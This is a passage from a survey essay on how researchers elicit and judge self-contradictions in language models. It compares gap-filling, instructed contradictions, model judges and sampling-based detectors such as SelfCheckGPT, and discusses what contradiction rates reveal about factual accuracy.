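A program called a MAX-SAT solver then decides which statements to treat as true, so as to satisfy the constraints with the greatest total weight. One of Jung and colleagues' examples is the statement Q, that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The model's reason for "False" was that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. Suppose this reason has a weight of 0.9, and that the model's reason for "True" was that Kirk commands a starship, with a weight of 0.3. Suppose also that there are two links, each with a weight of 1: the first reason rules out Q, and the second implies it. If Q is false, the solver can keep both links and the *Star Trek*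 reason by giving up the starship reason, for a total of 2.9. If Q is true, it has to give up the *Star Trek* reason instead, and the best total is 2.3. It therefore answers that Q is false. (The starship reason is actually true. The solver should have dropped the link from it to Q, but it has no way to know that.)

This procedure raised GPT-3's accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of common-sense questions, from 58.1% with an ordinary prompt to 72.5%. Part of the gain came from telling the model which verdict to defend, since accuracy was 68.4% when Jung and colleagues asked for reasons without supplying a verdict. Forcing a model to argue both sides can evidently bring out information that it would otherwise omit, which makes the procedure useful for collecting material but a poor way to find out what the model would assert if it weren't told which side to argue.

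### Ordering a contradiction

The most direct method is to ask for a contradiction in the prompt. This is an easy way to make test material for programs that detect contradictions, because whoever writes the prompt knows where the contradiction should be.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used this approach to build ContraTales, a set of 2,000 examples. Each story opens with a fact about a character, such as Jack having been bald for ten years, followed by several neutral sentences and two possible endings. Jack goes to the barber shop either for scalp oil, which is meant to be consistent with the opening, or for a haircut, which is meant to contradict it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the endings from instructions and sample stories.

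O'Neill and colleagues used the stories to test a detector that reads the internal activations of another model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, as it processes the text. The detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.75 on ContraTales and 0.99 on news summaries into which a model had inserted an invented detail. Both scores measure how well the detector works with Gemma, not how often o4-mini contradicts itself.

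It's unclear whether a single model wrote each contradiction. According to the main text, Claude Opus wrote the openings and o4-mini wrote the endings, but according to the appendix, o4-mini wrote both. If the main text is right, these are not self-contradictions, because a different model wrote each half.

Telling a model to write a contradiction also doesn't guarantee that it will write one. In one story a bald man gets a haircut, which is possible because many bald men still have hair at the sides. In another, Laura doesn't own a smartphone at the start and texts to reserve a table at the end, which she could do on an ordinary mobile phone. When a detector doesn't flag stories like these, the mistake may be in the human labels.

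In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) check their material more thoroughly. They generate pairs of conversations about the same document to rank models that act as judges. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in a single turn, and self-contradiction is one of seven possible flaws. For this flaw, a later turn must contradict an earlier correct claim, for example by shifting a qualifier, without a change in tone or length that would give it away. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

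Because the prompt specifies all three, Tang and colleagues have an answer key before any judge reads the conversations. Another model then checks that the flaw appears in the right turn and nowhere else, and that the document supports every other claim. Even so, a human audit found wrong labels among the items that judges found hardest. The test evaluates the 21 judges in the ranking, not the model that wrote the conversations, since that model was following instructions.

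*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao et al., 2026) tests whether groups of AI agents can find contradictions planted in software documentation. GPT-5.6 created the contradictions by rewriting passages in the documentation of 16 projects so that each conflicted with another passage. For example, one page of the manual for SymPy, a mathematics program, says that the test "x in A" works whenever SymPy can compute the answer. GPT-5.6 edited another page to say that the test always gives an error, even when the answer is easy to compute.

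Each of the 16 collections contains 20 such contradictions, hidden among unrelated passages. An edit stays in only if GPT-5.6, now acting as judge, approves it in all four runs. This should remove most of the failed attempts, but it probably also removes some real contradictions that GPT-5.6 has trouble recognising. On one version of the task, a single agent running Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the planted contradictions, and a group of eight found 57.5%. Here, too, the score measures how well the readers find contradictions. GPT-5.6 wrote its side of each conflict on request, and the other side comes from the projects' own documentation, so GPT-5.6 was not contradicting itself.

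In all three cases, the imaginary consistent model would have written the same kind of text. If anything, it would have done so more reliably, because writing a good contradiction requires keeping track of what the earlier text claims. The share of successful contradictions in such a set measures how well the writer follows instructions and how strictly the researchers filtered its work. The workers who built SNLI also wrote a definitely false caption for every picture, and nobody took this as evidence that they were confused about the subject matter.

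Cohen and colleagues' work includes a case that mixes the two kinds. Besides examining the models' ordinary answers, they told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to give false ones, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. An examiner then questioned each model about its own false claims and, by majority vote over three examinations, rejected between 76% and 99% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. Because the examinee was free to answer the questions however it liked, a transcript like this can look just like an elicited contradiction. But a consistent model that lied on request and then went back to answering honestly would also contradict its lie. The result is therefore good evidence that the examiner can spot a false claim, but not that the examinee is inconsistent.

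Instructed contradictions have a weakness even as tests of detectors. O'Neill and colleagues warn that errors written to order may have telltale patterns that natural errors lack, in which case a detector's score will be too high. A model told to contradict itself about Thomas Chapais's birthplace seems unlikely to choose two Quebec towns with nearly the same name. A detector trained on more obvious contradictions, such as those about bald men and haircuts, might miss one that subtle.

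| Method | What is fixed | What is free | Is the model told to disagree? | What a contradiction supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | The entity, preceding text, subject and relation | The object | No | The model gives conflicting answers about one fact |
| Input search | The premise | The hypothesis, which the search chooses, and the model's explanation | No | The model can produce conflicting explanations; the pair doesn't show how often, or whether the decision or the explanation is at fault |
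| Cross-examination | The original claim | The examiner's questions and the model's answers | No, though the examiner may be trying to refute it | The claim did not survive questioning; the model may have corrected itself |
| Maieutic prompting, reasons | The statement and the verdict to defend | The reasons | Yes, in effect | The model can argue for either verdict |
| Maieutic prompting, negation check | A statement and its negation | The answer to each, true or false | No | The model accepts or rejects both a statement and its negation |
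| Direct instruction | The earlier text and the order to contradict it | The wording of the contradiction | Yes | The writer can follow the order; the pair can test a detector |

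## Deciding whether two sentences contradict each other

After a gap-filling prompt produces a pair of sentences, a person or a model has to decide whether both could be true. Mündler and colleagues had people label the pairs from their main test set of 30 entities. For larger sets they used a language model, because every new generator writes new pairs and labelling them by hand takes a lot of work. Both people and models make mistakes. False alarms raise the self-contradiction rate and missed contradictions lower it, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common each mistake is.

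### The human labels

Mündler and colleagues used three annotators. One labelled every pair, and the other two each labelled a separate part of the set, so each pair received two labels. The annotators then discussed their labels to fix mistakes and resolve differences. For the few disagreements that remained, Mündler and colleagues used the label from the annotator who had labelled every pair.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

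κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. Mündler and colleagues report values of 88.9% and 82.7%, which are high for a task like this.

They still leave room for dispute, because contradictions are rare. If two annotators each call 10% of pairs contradictory, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.1² + 0.9²), so a kappa of 88.9% means that they agree on 98%. Out of 1,000 pairs, each annotator would mark 100 as contradictory, and 90 of these would be the same pairs. With a kappa of 82.7%, about 84 would be the same. Two careful people can therefore agree on nearly every pair and still disagree on a tenth or more of the pairs that each calls contradictory.

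### A model as judge

The judge receives the entity's name, the text before the original sentence, and the two sentences, labelled statements 1 and 2. Mündler and colleagues first ask it only to explain whether the statements contradict each other. In a second request, they ask it to conclude with Yes or No. For the Freeman pair, ChatGPT explained that one statement gave 1955 and the other 1960, so they could not both be true. It then answered Yes.

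The order matters because, if the model starts with Yes or No, nothing it writes afterwards can affect the verdict.

The human labels are used to measure a judge's precision (the share of flagged pairs that are contradictory) and its recall (the share of contradictory pairs that it flags). In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, the annotators found 200 contradictions among 1,401 of ChatGPT's pairs. As the judge, ChatGPT flagged 177 pairs, and the annotators agreed on 161 of them, so its precision was 91.0% (161/177) and its recall was 80.5% (161/200). Accuracy would be a poor measure because a judge that always answered No would be right about 86% of the time.

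The published version compares four ways of questioning ChatGPT about its own pairs:

| What the judge does | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Yes or No directly | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| Reasons step by step and concludes in one reply | 89.0% | 54.2% |
| Writes five explanations, then takes a majority vote | 86.9% | 77.7% |
| Writes one explanation, then answers Yes or No | 84.2% | 83.2% |

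Asking for an explanation first raised recall by almost 18 points over the direct question, with no loss of precision. Asking for numbered steps gave lower recall than asking for no reasoning. Mündler and colleagues think that asking for concrete steps often leads the model to reason incorrectly, which is plausible because the task is mostly to notice differences in detail, such as 1955 versus 1960. The 5.5-point gap in recall between one explanation and five may not mean much, since it amounts to 11 of the 200 contradictory pairs. Changing the judge's temperature made little difference, with recall staying between 82.7% and 84.4%.

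The explanations are less trustworthy than the verdicts. In one of its five explanations for the Freeman pair, ChatGPT claimed that Freeman was born in 1955, not 1960, although the correct year is 1957. It still reached the right verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on which year is correct. In the first version, ChatGPT's F1 score was 85.4% for detecting contradictions but only 14.2% for deciding, without outside sources, whether single sentences were factually correct.

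### Nebraska and California

Vicuna-13B was a much worse judge, finding only 25.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's pairs even with the explain-first prompt. Mündler and colleagues read some of the pairs it missed, including one about the musician Diane Arkenstone. One statement gave her birthplace as Nebraska and the other as California. ChatGPT judged the two statements contradictory, but Vicuna-13B judged them compatible and gave three reasons.

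The model's output included several ways to reconcile the statements that Arkenstone was born in Nebraska and that she was born in California. One was that both are US states, which is true but would help only if one state contained the other. Another was that she might have been born in Nebraska and later moved to California, which would explain why she lived in California but not why she was born there. The last was that she might have been born in California and made a mistake about it in an interview, but then the Nebraska statement is false and the two statements still contradict each other.

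An explanation helps only if the judge can tell good explanations from bad ones. When a weak model has to write an explanation before giving its verdict, the explanation can lead it to judge two clearly contradictory sentences compatible.

GPT-4 had a different problem. The published version tests each combination of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as generator and judge:

| Generator | Judge | Precision | Recall |
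|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 88.3% | 65.7% |

GPT-4's recall was 16.4 points lower on its own pairs than on ChatGPT's. Mündler and colleagues found that the differences within GPT-4's pairs are often subtler and harder to spot. This can't fully explain the drop, because subtle pairs should trouble ChatGPT too, and its recall fell by only 3.5 points between the same two sets. GPT-4 seems to have had particular trouble spotting its own contradictions, perhaps because whatever led it to write both sentences also led it to accept them as compatible.

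### Judges in 2025 and 2026

All of these judges are long out of date. Newer tests mostly use sets of several statements, and results vary greatly between models. The models that do well tend to be reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes a test with 380 sets of contradictory statements about where things lie on a fictional map. The model had to work out how two of the things were related or point out that the statements were inconsistent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, spotted the inconsistency in 99% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning, in 15%. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), GPT-4o scored 56% on sets of rules with an explicit contradiction added.

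*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) made the conflict harder to see. Its prompts contain a chain of if-then rules, a starting fact, and one premise that denies a step in the middle of the chain. The model must answer True, False or Indeterminate, and only Indeterminate counts as correct. Seven open-weight models without reasoning training scored between 0% and 0.3%, although all seven could follow a consistent chain of 128 steps without a mistake. Nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

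These scores probably understate what the models can detect. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt doesn't include an explanation that Indeterminate is the right answer when premises conflict. Even True is defensible, because in classical logic anything follows from inconsistent premises. The test does show that many models proceed despite a contradiction unless they are instructed to look for one, as they are in the judging prompt for sentence pairs.

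Very small models may not be usable as judges. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), 12 of the 18 models, which had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, detected fewer than 1% of contradictions, and seven of those 12 detected none. A Llama model with about a billion parameters correctly answered every question about chains of relations but none of the 4,957 questions that required recognising a contradiction.

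The best evidence on large recent models comes from Tang and colleagues, who planted flaws in conversations. Given a pair of conversations, a judge had to identify the worse one, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The researchers rate judges and pairs on one Elo scale, so a judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds of succeeding. The two hardest types of flaw, neither of them self-contradiction, have median ratings of 1525 and 1475, so a typical self-contradiction pair should be rated no higher than 1475. The top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is rated 1959, which gives it at least a 94% chance of succeeding on such a pair. The lowest-rated judge, gpt-oss-20b, has at most a 38% chance, even if self-contradictions are as easy as the easiest type. These estimates are rough, since a judge may be better or worse at contradictions than at other flaws.

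Tang and colleagues also found that models did better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on its own conversations but seventh on those by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in 2023. The difference is probably that GPT-5.5 and Opus were instructed to plant their contradictions and so could describe them, whereas GPT-4 wrote its contradictions by accident and was more likely to overlook that kind.

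None of these tests repeats the 2023 measurement, which used gap-filled pairs and human labels. Large reasoning models do well on harder material, so they would probably miss fewer than the 17% of clear contradictions that ChatGPT missed. It is less obvious what a better model should do with pairs on which people disagree.

### Pairs that careful readers dispute

ChatGPT wrote that Skopje lies in the central part of North Macedonia, on the Vardar River, and then that it lies in the northern part. Mündler and colleagues list this as a self-contradiction, which it is if "central" and "northern" refer to separate regions. But people often use both words loosely, and a city can be in the north of a country and also fairly central from east to west. Because the gap is for a location, naming two different parts of the country is arguably a change of answer, but a reader who takes each sentence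 as a rough description will find no conflict.

The pair about Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg is harder to judge. Llama2-70B-Chat wrote that he "was known for his conservative views and his support for the Austrian monarchy" and, in the alternative sentence, that he "was known for his liberal policies and his support for the arts." These could both be true, since plenty of rulers have held conservative views and introduced some liberal policies, and a man can be known for different things to different people. The earlier text also fits both sentences, because it describes him as a patron of artists and an ally of Austria. Still, a reader who saw the sentences side by side would suspect that the model had no settled account of his politics. ChatGPT, which acted as the judge, flagged the pair as contradictory.

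In another of their examples, Llama2-70B-Chat gives both 1968 and 1967 as the year the Army deployed Ron Ridenhour, who helped expose the My Lai massacre, to Vietnam. Unlike two different birth years for one person, these dates could both be true, because soldiers sometimes return for a second tour.

Research on natural language inference suggests that even more careful annotators would still disagree about some of these cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate, on a graded scale, how far one sentence supports another, and collected about 19,840 ratings for sentences from five well-known datasets, including SNLI. According to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), they showed that the disagreements were reproducible, which we wouldn't expect from carelessness alone. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*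 (2020) points out that people disagreed persistently about particular examples even though the datasets had high reported agreement overall.

That second paper also describes a different kind of disagreement. Its annotators often gave different labels because some of them had failed to imagine an alternative scenario, and usually only one label was correct. Discussion would help there, because one person could tell the others what they had missed. It would also help the annotators of Mündler and colleagues if one of them forgot that soldiers can serve two tours, but if they disagree about whether "central" excludes "northern", they can only agree on a convention.

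Disagreement also seems to grow with the amount of inference a pair requires. In *X-PARADE* (2023), annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked which information was the same, new, or possible to infer from the other paragraph. They agreed strongly on what was the same or new, but less on what a reader could infer. Seeing that two birth years conflict takes almost no inference, while finding a conflict in the sentences about the prince requires inferring that someone with conservative views would not be known for liberal policies.

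One response is to stop forcing every pair into a single label. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that variation between readers is inherent in understanding language, and that systems should learn to recognise ambiguous pairs. Annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) accompany each label with a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6. For Skopje, such explanations would show whether two people disagree about the geography or about the meaning of "central".

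A tester could report both the share of pairs that both annotators mark as contradictory and the share that at least one of them marks. In the earlier example with a kappa of 88.9%, both annotators mark 90 pairs out of 1,000 and at least one marks 110, so the rate is between 9% and 11%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes. It would be wider for pairs about reputations and political views. It would be a mistake to widen it to allow for excuses like Vicuna-13B's, because there is no reasonable reading on which Arkenstone was born in both Nebraska and California.

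### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

When a model judges the pairs, the share it flags can differ from the share that is contradictory. Mündler and colleagues tested a generator on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved text to work from. The judge still flagged 12.7% of pairs, and 83.8% of those flags were correct, so 10.6% of all pairs were confirmed contradictions. This is a lower bound because it excludes the false alarms but doesn't add the contradictions that the judge missed.

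The full correction needs recall as well:

true rate = flagged share × precision / recall

If recall on PopQA were 83.2%, as it was for ChatGPT's pairs in the main test, the true rate would be 12.8%, almost exactly the flagged share. If recall were 65.4%, the true rate would be 16.3%. Without labels for a sample of the unflagged pairs, we can't tell which estimate is closer.

Correcting for precision alone can mislead, as the counts from the first version show. ChatGPT flagged 12.6% of its pairs there, and removing the false alarms lowers this to 11.5%. The annotators' figure was 14.3%, so the correction moved the estimate further from the annotators' figure. The corrected number is fine as a minimum but is a poor estimate because it leaves out missed contradictions.

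Precision also doesn't carry over from one kind of pair to another. When ChatGPT judged pairs in which the second sentence paraphrased the first, it flagged six as contradictions and the annotators confirmed two, a precision of 33.3%. Its false-alarm rate may have been no higher than before, but these pairs contained almost no real contradictions, so a few false alarms outnumbered them. Anyone who changes the prompt, the generator or the subject matter needs to label a new sample.

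Unequal recall is a particular problem when models judge themselves. Suppose ChatGPT and GPT-4 both contradict themselves in 15% of pairs. With the recall figures from 2023, ChatGPT would detect contradictions in 12.5% of its pairs and GPT-4 in 9.9%. GPT-4 would look more consistent only because it missed more of its own contradictions.

In their first version, Mündler and colleagues saw an advantage in having one model both write the sentences and judge them. Every pair the model flags then shows a fault in the model, because it has either contradicted itself in writing or misjudged the pair. They suggested that this could help with debugging and left it for future work.

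The argument holds for pairs that clearly are or aren't contradictory. It is less secure for Skopje, because a borderline pair may be flagged without a mistake by either the model that wrote it or the judge. The argument also covers only flagged pairs, and a model that always answered No would flag none, however often it contradicted itself. ChatGPT flagged 177 pairs, of which 161 were writing errors and 16 were judging errors. It also missed 39 contradictions, each of which involved both kinds of error.

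## What a contradictory pair proves about truth

If two sentences really contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and nobody has to look anything up to know it. Mündler and colleagues call this a guarantee. The argument has two premises:

1. Both sentences make claims about the same thing.
2. Those claims cannot both be true.

It follows that at least one of the sentences is false.

The first premise fails when the two sentences differ in scope, as when one is about Chapais's appointment to the Senate and the other is about his appointment to the National Battlefields Commission. The second premise fails when the judge sees a conflict that isn't there, as a strict reader might in the two descriptions of Skopje's location. When ChatGPT judged its own pairs, about one in six of those it flagged as contradictory were not, so the argument doesn't hold for them.

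Because most of these contradictions depend on background knowledge K, a pair of sentences T and H strictly shows only that the three cannot all be true:

¬(T ∧ H ∧ K)

At least one of the sentences must be false, provided that K is true. For Freeman's two birth years, K is the fact that a person is born only once, which is certain. For the two years in which the Army supposedly deployed Ron Ridenhour to Vietnam, K is the assumption that he went only once. Someone who is 95% sure of that, and has no other reason to doubt the sentences, can be only about 95% sure that at least one of them is false.

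Two contradictory sentences can't both be true, whether or not the same model wrote them. If ChatGPT gave 1955 as Freeman's birth year and GPT-4 gave 1960, at least one of them would be wrong. When one model wrote both sentences, we know which model made the mistake, but not whether the user was misled, because the false sentence may be the second one, which the model wrote only for the test.

### Rates for four models

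The main test set of Mündler and colleagues contains 360 descriptions. Four models each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 entities, which range from Homer Simpson to the 1990–91 Austrian Hockey League season. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Model | Sentences per description | Self-contradiction rate | Contradictory sentences per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 | 15.7% | 2.0 |
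| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 17.7% | 1.7 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 11.3 | 19.0% | 2.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 7.3 | 22.9% | 1.7 |

The stronger models contradict themselves at lower rates, although part of the gap comes from the more random second sentences of Llama2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's advantage disappears if we count contradictions per description, because it wrote the longest texts. A GPT-4 description contained about two sentences that the model would contradict, slightly more than a Vicuna-13B description did.

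ChatGPT contradicted itself about both famous and obscure entities. On a second set of 100 entities, it flagged 12.7% of its own sentences as contradictory, and the share was higher for less popular entities. Nobody labelled that set by hand, so the figure includes ChatGPT's mistakes in judging the sentences.

These results are from 2023, and the models tested are now several generations old. Searches of the preprint literature found no repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may well have lower rates, so the 17.7% figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

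### How often the original sentence is false

A contradiction guarantees that at least one sentence in the pair is false, but often both are. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators labelled both sentences false, as they did for Freeman. In the other 36.9%, they labelled only one false. If the original is the false one in half of those, it is false in about 82% of all contradictions.

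That figure is probably too high because the annotators marked a sentence as non-factual unless they found support for it online. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, they found nothing on Wikipedia or in web searches that could settle the matter. Their rule would normally count both sentences in such a pair as false, even though one might be true. If exactly one is false in each of these pairs, the share of pairs with two false sentences drops from 63.1% to 27.9%, and the original sentence is false in about 64% of contradictions.

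So a contradiction is a strong reason to distrust the original sentence, though a long way from proof that it is false.

The method should be most useful for the pairs that nobody could check, since searching for sources doesn't help with them. These pairs made up 27.5% of GPT-4's contradictions, 30.1% of Llama2-70B-Chat's and 20.5% of Vicuna-13B's. Vicuna-13B has the lowest share because it often contradicted itself about basic facts that are easy to find online.

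But Mündler and colleagues' example of such a pair is the disputed one about Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg's politics, which is a poor case for a guarantee. This may be a general problem. Claims about a person's reputation or politics are hard to look up partly because they are vague, and vague claims rarely exclude each other. A birth year suits the argument much better, but one can usually look it up.

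### Questions with and without retrieved text

Mündler and colleagues also tested two of the models on 1,500 questions from PopQA. In one condition, the models answered from memory. In the other, a retrieval system supplied snippets of text to both the models and the judge when it predicted that the snippets would help. ChatGPT was the judge throughout, and people then read every pair it flagged.

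| Generator | Retrieved text | Flagged | Flags that were correct | Confirmed contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | 18.2% | 83.2% | 15.1% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 12.7% | 83.8% | 10.6% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | No | 38.0% | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | Yes | 21.5% | 74.2% | 16.0% |

Retrieval cut the confirmed rate by 30% for ChatGPT and by almost half for Llama2-70B-Chat. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer, so the model relied on its memory.

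The drop in contradictions doesn't imply an equal drop in false answers, because two answers based on the same snippet will tend to agree whether or not the snippet is right. If the snippet gives the wrong director for a film, a model that follows it will name the wrong director twice and pass the test. Retrieval probably made the answers more accurate, but we can't tell from the contradiction rate by how much.

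### Errors that repeat

The same problem affects answers from memory. ChatGPT had no contradictory pair for 82.3% of its sentences, and any of those could still be false. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce the same incorrect content consistently, and their method cannot detect this.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common this is. They asked models questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia) and took each model's most probable answer. When that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

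They did this with nine Qwen and Llama models that had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

A falling contradiction rate can therefore exaggerate how much a model has improved. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a small model makes 20 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 5 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones. The errors that a consistency test could catch fall by 75%, but total errors fall by only 50%, from 30 to 15. The share of errors that the test could catch drops from two thirds to one third.

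Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors, using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector based on how much the sampled answers vary scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since these errors were chosen because the samples agree.

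The results for detectors that don't compare samples are more informative. Detecting self-consistent errors from the probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.46 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. Both methods did better on inconsistent errors. A small network trained to spot errors from the model's internal activations did best, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when its training and test questions came from the same set. The activations therefore contain some sign of these errors that repeated answers don't reveal.

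A second model can expose some errors that self-contradiction can't. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The falsehood argument also holds when the two sentences come from different models, so a tester could give the gap-filling prompt to a second model as well and treat a conflict between the two as proof that at least one is wrong. This would no longer measure self-contradiction.

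A temperature of 0.5 favours repetition, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent might have varied at 1.0. They might also have varied if the question had been worded differently.

### Removing the conflict

A contradictory pair doesn't show which sentence is false, so Mündler and colleagues don't try to choose. They give a model both sentences and tell it to remove the conflicting information from the original. The Freeman sentence became "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." They repeat this for three rounds and then delete any sentence that the judge still flags. With ChatGPT in every role, this removed 89.5% of the contradictions.

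Removing a contradiction does not always make a text less false. In the *Black Mirror* example, Vicuna-13B's original sentence, which placed the series' debut on Channel 4, was true. The false claim of a Netflix debut appeared only in the second sentence, which no user would have seen. The revised sentence was "The series moved to Netflix for subsequent seasons."

The original contained nothing false, so the revision only removed true information. It dropped the disputed detail, Channel 4, and also the year 2011, on which both sentences agreed.

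Mündler and colleagues argue that a contradiction like this reflects uncertainty within the model, and that removing it improves factuality. That is a reasonable policy for someone with no outside sources because, even on the lower estimate above, the original sentence is false in most contradictions. Cutting the disputed detail will therefore usually remove an error, though it does not in the *Black Mirror* example.

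Their measure of lost information would also fail to detect the damage. They report that the revised texts kept 100.8% of the "informative facts", but they count a sentence as informative if it doesn't trigger a contradiction, whether or not it is true. By that count, replacing the uninformative original *Black Mirror* sentence with the shorter one is a gain.

### Checking against many samples

A user who could see twenty answers about *Black Mirror* would have a better basis for choosing between Channel 4 and Netflix. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a detector built on this idea. It sends the original request to the model several more times, with no added constraints, and checks how well the new texts support each sentence of the first one.

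To test its method, SelfCheckGPT had GPT-3 write 238 passages about people with Wikipedia biographies, at a temperature of 0, and then 20 more versions of each at 1.0. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found that 73% contained some false information.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. In the most accurate, ChatGPT reads one sample at a time and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over N samples:

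S = (1/N) Σ xₙ

A high score means that the sentence is probably false. Suppose 3 of 20 new descriptions of Freeman say he was born on August 15, 1955, while 9 give another date and 8 don't mention his birth. The sentence with the 1955 date then scores 17/20, or 0.85.

Of those 17 "No" answers, only 9 come from contradictions. The other 8 come from samples that don't mention the date, so they don't show whether it is right. A true but minor detail can get a high score because the model seldom mentions it. The main advantage of a gap-filling prompt is that it avoids this problem by making the model address the fact in question. A high SelfCheckGPT score doesn't guarantee that something is false, as a contradictory pair does, but it applies to the original sentence rather than to the pair.

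The scores detected false sentences well in practice. Manakul and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is high when a detector ranks false sentences above true ones. A random ranking scores 72.96 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences are false. The prompting version scored 93.42, and a version using a natural language inference model scored 92.50. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.51.

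A harder test was to find serious errors in passages that were not entirely invented. The prompting version scored 53.19, against 29.72 for a random ranking. When the same judge compared the sentences with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of GPT-3's samples, its score rose to 65.26. In the easier test, it scored 93.59 with the Wikipedia paragraph, almost the same as with the samples. Self-consistency seems nearly as good as a reference text for detecting entirely invented passages but worse for finding mistakes in mostly accurate ones, perhaps because the model repeats more of those mistakes in its samples.

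Cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and the human scores only slightly, from 78.3 to 76.5 (out of 100). A simple calculation suggests that the first few samples provide most of the benefit. If a wrong date has an 80% chance of recurring in each new answer, one answer has a 20% chance of exposing it, four have a 59% chance, and twenty have an almost 99% chance. No number of samples can expose a wrong date that recurs in every answer.

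Four samples may even take fewer tokens than the two-sentence check. For a ChatGPT description of average length, four new versions and a separate prompt for each sentence and sample would take about 46 times as many tokens as the description, not counting the instructions. Mündler and colleagues used 79 times as many. Twenty samples would take about 230 times as many. The version with an inference model avoids most of this token use, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, still includes that version.

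It is still unclear which method is more accurate. Mündler and colleagues report that their judging prompt beat SelfCheckGPT on pairs, and that an adapted form of the prompt beat it on single sentences with 20 samples. But they compared their prompt with only three of SelfCheckGPT's five versions, which had scored between 82 and 86 in the original study, and left out the two that had scored above 92.

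Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, combine many samples with the triples that gap-filling uses. A language model splits the original text into facts such as (Robert Smith; member of; The Cure). In the simplest version, the score of a fact is the share of samples that don't contain it:

H(f) = 1 − (samples containing f) / (all samples)

In the most accurate version, a language model checks whether each sample supports the fact. A sentence gets the score of its most doubtful fact.

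At the sentence level, this did not improve on SelfCheckGPT's prompting version. On the passages from the SelfCheckGPT study, it had an AUC-PR of 92.45, compared with 93.60 for the prompting version, both using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Most of the benefit again came from the first five samples.

The separate scores are more useful for corrections. In a sentence like the one about *Black Mirror*, they could flag the channel as doubtful without flagging the year. Sawczyn and colleagues asked a model to correct passages without consulting any sources. When they didn't point out any errors, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. This rose to 25% when they gave the model a list of doubtful sentences, and to 31% when they gave it a list of doubtful facts. Even with the list of facts, 64% of the sentences were false, since the model had to correct its errors from the same memory that had produced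 them.

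## Whether contradictions show uncertainty or inconsistency

A model can contradict itself just because it is unsure of an answer and has to give one anyway. Suppose a model's credences for Freeman's birth year are 0.40 for 1955, 0.35 for 1960 and 0.25 for 1957. These credences are coherent, since the years exclude each other and the credences add up to 1. If a program picks a year at random in proportion to them each time someone asks, the answers will often differ even though the credences never change. Similarly, someone who has to guess twice how the same hidden coin landed might say heads and then tails without believing both.

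"Credence" here means only the probability a model gives to an answer. The next section asks whether such probabilities amount to beliefs.

### How often random answers conflict

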